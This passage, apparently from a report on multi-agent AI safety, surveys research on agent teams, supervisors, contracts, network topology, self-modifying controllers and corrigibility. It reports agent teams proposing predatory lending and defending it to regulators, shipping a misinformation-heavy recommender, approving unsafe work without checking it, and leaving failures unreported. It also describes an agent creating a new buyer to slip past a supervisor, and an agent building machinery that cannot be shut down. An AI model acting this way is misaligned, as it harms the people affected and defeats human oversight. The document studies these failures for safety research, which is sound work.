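That figure is too high, because the labeling software searched for text patterns and often misread what a skill did. After a person checked 200 of the matches, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. With a further assumption, this comes to about 4% of the pairs, or roughly 8,600. Whether an agent would use a dangerous combination depended mainly on the model. Given the same request, one Claude model went ahead and another refused. The theorem therefore covers what the parts could do together, not what they would choose to do.

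### The same model alone and in a team

Those choices can change when agents work together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic that gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

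Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized. Agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst exchanged emails, and one of them wrote a proposal for the client. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The business grade used criteria from consulting competitions, such as whether the proposal addressed the client's actual problem and gave specific steps. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's principles in eight areas, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedoms. Shen and colleagues do not present it as a complete measure of ethics.

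The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to choose 50 news articles to recommend, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured the news program's views and share of misinformation, and the sepsis program's cost and share of missed cases.

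On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one consulting task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. In its data, the most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of minorities, who took longer to repay and paid more fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

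Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Refusals account for only a small part of this gap. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got very high ethics grades, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left refusals out.

The model graders might also have favoured cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. They did not tell the raters whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethics experts, so the individual ratings may be unreliable. But the gap is large, and it can't be due to a bias that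 only the model graders have.

### Narrow tasks and deferential reviewers

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two main reasons for the gap. One was that dividing a task narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering them. Agents tended to ignore any constraint that the manager did not write into their sub-task.

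One team of agents built a news recommender whose documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal. But a different agent from the one that wrote the documentation wrote the code that ranked articles, and it placed them higher if they were likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommended articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. This looks more like a programming error than a decision to put views first, but the effect on readers is the same. Shen and colleagues accept that ordinary failures of capability can cause failures of alignment.

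The other reason was that agents who noticed a problem often failed to correct it. In the consulting teams, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and later stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In a software team, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. Having a reviewer may even have made things worse, if each agent assumed that someone else was checking for harm.

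The transcripts make these explanations plausible but can't show how much of the gap each one caused. The team's structure seems to have mattered less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and the gap did not depend strongly on size or structure. But ethics scores rose with the share of agents given ordinary instructions rather than told to ignore ethics.

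### Do better models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulting** | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| **News** | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
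| **Sepsis** | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In the consulting and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap and the team's business advantage both almost disappeared, which suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from the team doing things that a single agent would not do. In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of teams and single agents equally, so the gap stayed the same.

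The gap was mostly absent in two OpenAI models, but this isn't very reassuring. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores even when it worked alone. GPT-5 Mini worked poorly in teams, partly because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

All of these models are now out of date. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested five Claude models on similar tasks. In the software tasks, each team had a manager and eight programmers. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

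The next table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.1** | 5 | 15 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 1 | 14 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 35 | 12 |
| **Opus 4.7** | 36 | 17 |
| **Mythos Preview** | 59 | 3 |

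Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. So more capable models do not reliably have smaller gaps, and a good result in one task does not predict the result in another. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they did not test Claude Fable 5.2, the model used in Martin's team of 1,000 agents.

These scores measure which side of a trade-off a system favoured, not how good its software was. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, however wasteful it was. Still, an operator who had tested only the single agent would not have known that the team would miss so many more cases.

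Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, and the 16% could have been due to chance. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap.

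An agent that ignores a problem outside its own task may be doing what it was trained to do. Developers want agents to follow instructions closely, because an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also do harm. But when every agent in a team keeps to its own task, none is responsible for requirements that apply to the whole system.

### Requirements that weaken on the way

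Even if one agent takes a requirement seriously, the next may not receive it as a requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent had correctly found an unmet condition that should have stopped the work. When the next agent received only a summary or a plan, the condition repeatedly became a caveat that the agent could acknowledge and then set aside. When the researchers passed on the condition's status directly, it remained binding every time. For the buyers, "B must not order until A's order is cancelled" might become "note that A has an open order". B would then know about the order but not that it has to wait.

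Reports of failure can get lost in the other direction. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that told a helper to look up economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, so the helper could not open the page. The helper did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because it never had a fact it needed. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a research department's agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email about the fix. Both agents follow every rule they know about, but only the research department's records show that the project's name is confidential. Wu and Gong tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic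 and Google in similar workflows, and the models broke the rules in 14% to 98% of cases.

A supervisor that sees only the marketing department's records cannot reliably prevent this, because the same email would be harmless if the project were public. It has the same problem as the supervisor that could not see A's telephone orders. Wu and Gong's solution is to label the information with its source and keep that label attached even when a model paraphrases the text. Before an agent acts, a checker asks the department that supplied the information whether the action is allowed, and receives only a yes or no.

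Wu and Gong prove that such checks are enough if some department's own records always contain the reason to block the action. This condition excludes the case in Spera's theorem, where each department holds a harmless fact and the danger appears only when someone combines them.

### What would make safety compose?

Engineers have a general method for drawing conclusions about a whole from its parts, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part gets a contract with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about what happens if the assumption is true. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this to language-model agents. Let M contain every behaviour a part can produce, G the behaviours that meet the guarantee, and Ē those in which the assumption is false. The part fulfils its contract if

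M ⊆ G ∪ Ē.

For example, a refund agent's contract may assume that a policy service supplies the correct refund limit, and guarantee that the agent never exceeds the limit it is given. Software turns each contract into a simple checking program, which can block the agent's tool calls or grade a record of them afterwards. Separating the assumption from the guarantee also helps show what went wrong. If the policy service supplied a false limit, the agent may have kept its contract even though the refund was too large.

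To draw a conclusion about the whole system, the designer must show that something in it makes each assumption true and that the guarantees together imply the rule. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards combining contracts in this way. Contracts are easy to combine incorrectly. Suppose A's contract assumes that B places no order and guarantees at most one purchase in total, while B's contract is the same with the names swapped. If both buyers order, both assumptions are false, so each buyer has fulfilled its contract even though together they have broken the rule.

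The two contracts fail because each relies on the other. A shared log can remove this circularity. Suppose the log guarantees, whatever the buyers do, that each order appears in it before anyone can place another. A and B each assume that the log is accurate and guarantee to order only when it is empty. The log's guarantee makes both assumptions true. The rule then holds, because the log won't be empty by the time anyone can place a second order.

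No one can guarantee that a language model will check the log every time, so a supervisor has to block its order whenever the log is not empty. The guarantee then comes from the agent and its supervisor together.

A guarantee can also stop being true when other parts change. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) considers teams of learning agents that reuse policies, or ways of acting, from earlier tasks. Each agent measured how well a policy worked while its teammates were acting in a particular way, so the measurement may be wrong if the teammates now act differently.

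The paper gives two conditions under which a team that mixes the policies does at least as well as it would with the best of its earlier joint policies. The measurements must still be correct for the new team, and the choice that looks best to each agent separately must also be best for the whole team. The teammates' behaviour is, in effect, an unstated assumption of the contract.

Contracts work best for requirements that a program can check at each step. "Don't miss sick patients to save money" is harder to enforce, because no single tool call breaks it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to keep such a requirement in force. Reviews by the manager, the other programmers or dedicated reviewers did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably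 help either.

The most reliable method was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements, share it with every programmer, and put one programmer in charge of the finished system's safety. This safety lead could change any file, including other programmers' work. With both the document and the safety lead, teams were about as safe as single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, they came within a few points of single agents, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points behind.

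The two measures seem to work differently. The document probably made each agent more cautious within its own sub-task, since it did not make agents test the whole program more often. The lead made it more likely that someone would run the assembled program and fix what was wrong. The lead also had more authority than the reviewers, who could only ask for changes. Repeating a constraint in every sub-task is therefore useful, but it does not replace testing the whole program.

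Testing the assembled system can be simple. If the team that built the faulty news recommender had run it on the articles whose accuracy they already knew, they would have seen that it favoured false ones. For installed skills, Wang and colleagues offer a program that checks the whole set whenever a user adds a skill. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it detects only the ten combinations on its list.

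A test result applies only to the team and tasks tested. Going by the sepsis results, an operator who replaced Opus 4.1 with Mythos Preview would have widened the gap between the team and a single agent from 5 points to 59. The operator would have had to retest the team to find this out, even if the new model had passed every test alone.

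## How much does the pattern of connection matter?

Old test results can also become unreliable when an operator keeps every agent and every instruction but changes the *topology*, meaning who receives whose messages, in what order, and who decides last. Control theory has exact results about the effects of topology for very simple parts, but for language models there are only experiments, and their results conflict on how much topology matters.

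### A leader and its followers

In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009), Rahmani, Ji and colleagues studied networks in which most agents are followers. A follower's state is a number, such as its position along a road, that always moves towards its neighbours' states. One agent, the leader, ignores this rule, and an operator can set its state to any value at any time. The network is steerable if the leader is the only driver node the operator needs.

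Suppose the leader connects to two followers, P and Q, which do not connect to each other. Let u, p and q be the states of the leader and the two followers. Then

dp/dt = u − p

dq/dt = u − q

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u:

d(p − q)/dt = −(p − q)

The gap between P and Q therefore shrinks at the same rate whatever the leader does. If P and Q start together, the leader can move the pair anywhere but cannot separate them, so the network is not steerable.

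Now put the same three agents in a line, with the leader at one end, P in the middle and Q at the other end:

dp/dt = (u − p) + (q − p) = u − 2p + q

dq/dt = p − q

The leader now reaches Q only through P, so Q responds later than P, and the operator can use this delay. Suppose both followers start at 0, and the operator wants P at 1 and Q at 0 after one second. The signal u = t³ + 8t² − 2 achieves this, where t is the time in seconds. The leader starts at −2, which draws both followers backwards, and finishes at 7. P responds first to the late forward pull, so it reaches 1 just as Q gets back to 0. Other targets need other signals, but a suitable one always exists. The followers won't stay at their targets, though, because Q immediately starts moving towards P.

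Rahmani and colleagues prove that one leader cannot steer a network if some followers could swap places without changing any connection, including the connections to the leader. A ring with one leader always has this symmetry, because its two sides mirror each other.

A network without symmetry may still not be steerable. A leader that connects to every follower pulls equally on all of them, so it can shift their average but not the differences between them, however the followers connect to one another. It is therefore badly placed to direct followers individually unless it can send them different signals.

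Rahmani and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that a line with an even number of agents is steerable whichever agent leads. A line of six agents led by the one in position 2 is not steerable. If xᵢ is the state of the agent in position i, the quantity x₁ − (x₃ + x₄ − x₆) shrinks at a fixed rate whatever the leader does. Designers should therefore do the calculation for their own network rather than rely on its shape.

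These results assume that the followers obey a simple linear rule and that the connections never change. Small differences between the followers can also change the results. If Q reacted twice as fast as P, a leader connected to both could move them apart. Language-model agents do not average their neighbours' states, so these equations cannot predict what a team of them will do.

Being unable to steer a network is sometimes an advantage. Suppose P and Q must never be further apart than when they started. With the leader between them, this rule holds even if an attacker takes over the leader, but in the line, the attacker could use the leader to break it.

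### The same four agents in 24 orders

In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which language-model agents speak affects their decisions. They generated 5,760 loan applications, one for every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents running on the same model assessed each application: a risk manager, a regulator, a data scientist and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

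Four agents can speak in 24 different orders. The table shows the share of applications approved under the strictest and most lenient orders.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval | Highest approval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2, 3B** | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 points |
| **Llama 3.1, 70B** | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | about 22 points |
| **Qwen 2.5, 72B** | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

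The paper's main text gives a range of 14 points for the large models, but the full results in its appendix show these wider ranges. With so many applications, even a 14-point range would be far too large to be due to chance. Switching the 70B model from the strictest order to the most lenient would change the decision for at least 1,250 of the applicants. Approval tended to be lower when the risk manager or regulator spoke early, and higher when the data scientist or consumer advocate did.

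In the small model, the agents agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. In the large models, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The order made a difference, which it wouldn't have done if each agent would have reached the same answer alone, so the later agents must have been following the earlier ones.

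In a Cartesian frame, the last agent controls the decision, because it has seen everything and can still choose either answer. The first agent controls nothing, because the last one can always overrule it. In practice, the last agent in the large-model teams almost never used this power.

If later agents almost never disagree with the first, the team should approve about as often as the first agent would alone. The order would then matter mainly because it determines whose judgment the others copy. But Bajaj and colleagues also report that the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each acted alone, which is hard to reconcile with such high agreement. Whatever the explanation, an operator who runs four large-model agents in sequence does not get four independent assessments.

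Wording also mattered. When an agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the sequence tended to treat this as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same data. In the experiments on unmet conditions, by contrast, agents passed on firm requirements as mere caveats.

Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents assess each application separately and a judge, running on the same model, make the final decision. This removed the effect of order. But with the small model, the judge approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. Approving nearly everyone makes the approval rates of different ethnic groups almost equal, so the system would look fair but be useless to a lender. With the 70B model, the judge approved about 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of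 those with high scores.

The problem with the small model therefore arose because the system relied on a judge and the model was bad at judging. A program that counted the votes would not have this bias, although it would need a rule for ties. The agents vote on only one yes-or-no question, so they would also avoid the contradictions that can arise when voting on several connected questions.

### What does an error amplification of 17 mean?

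Agents that work separately can't copy one another's mistakes, but something still has to catch the ones they make. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4. The first figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, though it is easy to misread it that way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), for example, compares both figures with ratios of failure probabilities.

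The figures cannot mean this, because the single agents in the study already failed at 53% of their tasks. They instead estimate how much extra computing work came from coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. The next table compares these estimates with each design's failure rate. In a decentralised team, the agents debate directly with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator as well as direct links between agents.

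| Design | Tasks completed | Failure rate compared with one agent | Reported error amplification | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 46.6% | 1 | 1 | none |
| **Independent** | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| **Decentralised** | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| **Centralised** | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| **Hybrid** | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

The failure ratios in the table are calculated from the average completion rates. The paper reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is also far below 17. In its statistical analysis, error amplification had no significant effect on performance once other design features were accounted for.

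The independent design was also unusually weak, because it joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor results are evidence that someone should check the answers, but they don't show that agents should avoid working independently.

Whether a central orchestrator is better than direct discussion depends on the task. The next table shows how each type of team changed the completion rate relative to a single agent.

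| Task | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| **Web research** | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| **Office work** | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| **Fixing software** | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| **Crafting objects in Minecraft** | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The two designs differ by less than 10 percentage points on each of these tasks, while using a team at all brings anything from a large gain to a large loss, depending on the task. Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but crafting does not. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the remaining agent did necessary work.

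### How a false claim spreads

Average completion rates don't show how an error gets from one agent to another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a type of model that researchers use for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i accepts a false claim in round t. Let β be the probability that an agent picks up the claim from a colleague who accepts it, and δ the probability that an agent who accepts it drops it in the next round. Then

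sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already accepted the claim and still does. The second is the chance that it newly accepts it. For example, if β is 50% and an agent reads messages from two colleagues who both accept the claim, the chance that it picks up the claim is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

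While few agents accept the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ > δ.

Here ρ is the *spectral radius* of the network, which measures how strongly messages feed back through it. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. For teams of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values, the expected number of agents that accept the claim would at first multiply by about 2.5 each round.

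Nothing feeds back in a one-way chain, so ρ is zero and this condition never holds. An error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end, so a designer can't conclude that a pipeline is safe just because the condition doesn't hold.

Xie and colleagues tested how errors spread in six software packages for building agent teams. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up accepting the notice, even though some of these teams included reviewers. The error moved from one agent to the next in chains, but in teams with an orchestrator, it spread to all the workers at once after the orchestrator accepted it.

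In two packages with an orchestrator, how far an error spread also depended on where it began. An error that began with the orchestrator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one package and 9.7% in the other. An orchestrator can therefore stop most of its workers' errors from spreading.

The orchestrator's errors spread furthest, which is a reason to check its messages most carefully. A designer seeking accuracy might still give the orchestrator a weaker model than the workers, because in the web research tests of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse.

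Not every false claim spreads so easily. The notice was in an agent's own instructions, which developers train models to follow. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, with no appeal to authority. In LangChain, one of the packages, such a claim affected the final result in at most 3.3% of runs for any type of task. How much agents trust the source may therefore matter as much as how they are connected.

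### Fifteen levels of delegation

A designer can choose a level of control between full central control and none. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 levels of delegation in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, using the same five agents and model throughout. At level 0, a central planner chose the workers, reviewed their results and changed the plan if necessary. At level 1, whichever agent held the task could do it, split it or pass it on.

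At the levels in between, a coordinator divided the task, then randomly sent each piece to either the centralised or the decentralised system. Up to level 0.5, the pieces were small, and the chance of a piece going to the decentralised system rose from almost zero to 100%. Above 0.5, the pieces were larger and the chance started again from almost zero, so a higher level doesn't always mean less central control.

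The table compares accuracy at the two extremes with accuracy at the best level in between. The MMLU-Pro exam appears twice because the agents had practised on different material before each test.

| Test | Level 0 | Best middle level | Chance of decentralised handling at that level | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning puzzles (BBH)** | 21.7% | 88.7% | almost 100% | 95.3% |
| **Contest mathematics (AIME)** | 61.9% | 66.7% | 20% | 48.1% |
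| **MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH** | 66.2% | 85.6% | 100% | 84.1% |
| **MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro** | 70.5% | 84.8% | 50% or almost 0% (tie) | 64.3% |
| **Graduate-level questions (RBench-T)** | 55.8% | 73.0% | almost 0% | 55.4% |
| **Another reasoning test (SMFR)** | 24.3% | 41.1% | almost 0% | 4.2% |

A middle level beat both extremes in five of the six settings, but this is weak evidence for mixing central and local control. A mixture was the sole winner only in contest mathematics. In three of the other four settings, the best level sent all or almost none of the pieces to the decentralised system, and in the fourth, a mixture tied with a level that sent almost none. At all these levels the coordinator divided the task first, which may be what helped. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dividing the task from other changes.

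Peng and colleagues also tested 13 middle levels and only two extremes, so a middle level was more likely to get the top score by luck. This matters most where the lead was small, as in contest mathematics and the first MMLU-Pro setting. They ran each level only two or three times.

The variance in results between runs was 1.1 to 4 times as high with larger pieces as with small ones. An operator who needs predictable behaviour may therefore do better to delegate in small pieces, even where larger ones give higher accuracy.

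The study measured only accuracy and consistency, and its tasks had no rule for the agents to break. The level of connection that works best for answering exam questions could work badly for keeping a team within its budget.

### Does topology decide whether a system is safe?

Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety and fairness depend on topology, not on the scale or alignment of the models. Other work confirms that topology can have large effects. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model the same and varied the connections between agents. In large teams, the coordination success rate ranged from more than 90% to less than 30%.

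But across the 90 consultancies sampled in the experiment on AI organizations, the ethics gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on size or structure. The two findings are compatible if the effect of topology depends on who the agents are. If all four credit agents had the same instructions, changing their order would make no difference. Order mattered because the risk manager and the consumer advocate had different priorities. The members of each consultancy had different jobs but worked towards the same business goal, so it may have mattered less who spoke to whom.

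The two experiments also measured different things. The credit experiment measured approval rates, and a rate of 93% is not in itself more or less safe than one of 71%. The experiment shows that an arbitrary choice of order can change thousands of decisions, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to justify them, but it doesn't show which order does less harm. The consultancy experiment directly measured how ethical the proposals were, but it tested for an overall pattern across many structures, so it could have missed one that was much worse than the rest.

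The credit experiment does not support the part of the claim about scale and alignment. The range of approval rates was much smaller in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, and the judge that approved almost everyone was a problem only with the smaller model. Both results suggest that scale matters. Bajaj and colleagues did not compare models with better and worse alignment, so their experiment can't show that alignment is unimportant.

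Their advice to test a system under several arrangements before using it is sound either way. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can speak in more than 3.6 million orders. But if later agents mostly follow the first, an operator could learn a lot from ten tests, each with a different agent going first.

When a supervisor enforces a rule, most of the topology doesn't affect whether the agents follow it. The two buyers could take turns, work separately or report to an orchestrator, and they would still keep to one purchase as long as no connection let either of them bypass the supervisor. The arrangement might affect which of them buys and how good the purchase is.

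## Does control last when the parts can change the system?

A buyer that cannot bypass the supervisor may be able to create another buyer that can. Suppose the supervisor watches the accounts of A and B, and A sets up a third buyer, C, with its own account. A and C can then each make a purchase. The supervisor is still working as designed, but its guarantee covers only A and B.

Most guarantees about supervisors, contracts and networks assume that the components, their links and their goals are fixed. OpenAI intended the agents in Davenport's example to work separately, but in July 2026 they organised themselves into what some of them called a "collective" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A system's real structure may therefore differ from its design.

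### Five levels of self-modification

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify systems by what they can change about themselves while running. They call the authority to make these changes *agency* and distinguish it from autonomy, the ability to act without outside help. A thermostat that always follows the same rule is autonomous but has no agency.

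The table applies their five levels to a system that runs a greenhouse. Each level includes the powers of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the system can change | Greenhouse example | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | nothing | opens a vent by a fixed amount for each degree of excess heat | only ordinary delays |
| **2** | its settings and memory | learns how far to open the vent | responses that drift over time |
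| **3** | which ready-made controller or tool it uses | switches between a temperature controller and a humidity controller | sudden switches, and delays in deciding |
| **4** | how its components connect | inserts a weather forecaster before the vent controller | jumps when the flow of information changes |
| **5** | its goals and its own design | decides to save energy and writes a new controller for this | a target that moves |

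Control theory has methods for analysing each of these changes separately. Eslami and Yu ask what happens when one system makes several of them at once and decides for itself when to make them.

### Two good controllers and a bad switch

Level 3 can already cause trouble, because switching between two controllers that each work well may produce a system that works badly. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes that switching can also stabilize a system whose controllers are unstable.

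Suppose the greenhouse has a temperature error T and a humidity error H, and both should be zero. Each controller removes the present errors but has a side effect:

- the temperature controller changes T to 0 and H to 2T;
- the humidity controller changes T to 2H and H to 0.

The system might sensibly use the controller for whichever error is larger. The table gives T and then H after each step.

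| Step | Temperature controller only | Humidity controller only | Controller for the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **1** | 0, 4 | 2, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 32, 0 |

Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. When the system keeps switching between the two, each controller has to deal with the side effect of the one before it, and the error doubles every step.

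The standard remedy is a minimum time between switches, called a *dwell time*. In this example, two steps are enough, because each controller then has time to remove its own side effect.

More generally, suppose each controller has a measure of error that shrinks at a rate r while that controller runs. After a switch, the new controller's measure may be up to ν times as high as the old one's. If switches are τ seconds apart, the error changes by a factor of at most νe^(−rτ) from one switch to the next. This factor is below one if

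τ > (ln ν)/r.

In a simulation by Eslami and Yu, r was 0.609 and ν was 2.2, so the formula should guarantee stability above a minimum of about 1.3 seconds. They report the observed limit as about 1.2 seconds in the text but 1.35 in a caption. If the caption is right, at least one of the estimated constants is wrong.

A designer can enforce a dwell time by leaving a gap between the thresholds for switching. For example, if a heater turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the temperature changes by at most 0.1 degrees a minute, at least 20 minutes pass between switches.

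Testing is a less reliable way to rule out bad switching. For linear systems with two changing quantities, like the greenhouse, it is enough to check that errors die away under each controller alone and under every repeating pattern of switches. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that this check isn't enough in general, so an agent could pass every test with a repeating pattern and still fail with one that never repeats.

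A dwell time, or minimum wait between switches, works because errors fade while a controller runs, but waiting doesn't undo a purchase. Suppose one supervisor allows only A to buy and another allows only B. Either supervisor alone limits the pair to one purchase. But if A buys under the first and the system later switches to the second, B can buy too, however long the system waited. To prevent that second purchase, the new supervisor needs the old one's record of purchases.

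### A shared budget for change

Adaptation, delays and changes of goal also slow the rate at which errors shrink. Eslami and Yu combine these effects in what they call a stability budget:

r > a + g + d + (ln ν)/τ + (ln ν′)/τ′.

Here a is the penalty for adapting settings, g for revising goals and designs, and d for delays. The last two terms are the penalties for switching controllers and rewiring the system. Faster change in one place therefore requires slower change elsewhere. In the simulation, a modest rate of adaptation adds a penalty of 0.12, which raises the minimum time between switches from 1.3 to 1.6 seconds.

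Eslami and Yu tested the budget with two runs. In one, the total counted against the budget was 0.392, well below the limit of 0.609, and the error died away. In the other, the total was 5.271, almost nine times the limit, and the error grew. Neither total was close to the limit, so the runs show little about how accurate it is.

The theorem behind the full budget also has a flaw. Its measure of error includes the sizes of the settings and design variables, but the theorem requires this measure to keep shrinking even when those values are fixed, which is impossible unless they are all zero. Measuring only the physical state and memory seems to repair the theorem.

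The budget is difficult to apply to a team. If one part controls adaptation, another controls switching and a third causes most of the delay, each may use 40% of the margin and appear safe, while together they use 120%. Eslami and Yu point out that no single part can generally check the condition. They suggest that the parts share a budget or that a supervisor regulate them, but they analyse only a single agent. They also acknowledge that the necessary constants may be hard to estimate for a language model.

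A system that stays within its budget may still settle on the wrong target. For example, a Level 5 greenhouse might choose to save energy by letting the plants freeze, and it could reach that state quickly and smoothly. People therefore need to be able to stop the system and anything it has built.

### Will a successor accept shutdown?

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. They study the simple case of a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, then stop. It should not prevent or cause the press, and it should create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

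One proposal is to make the agent indifferent to the shutdown button. The agent has one score for normal operation and another for shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent's score is adjusted so that its expected score is the same as if nobody had. The agent then gains nothing by influencing whether anyone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues show that such an agent will not pay even the smallest cost to keep its successors stoppable. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button costs the agent one point:

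| | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score if someone presses | Compensation | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinery that can stop** | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| **Machinery that cannot stop** | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

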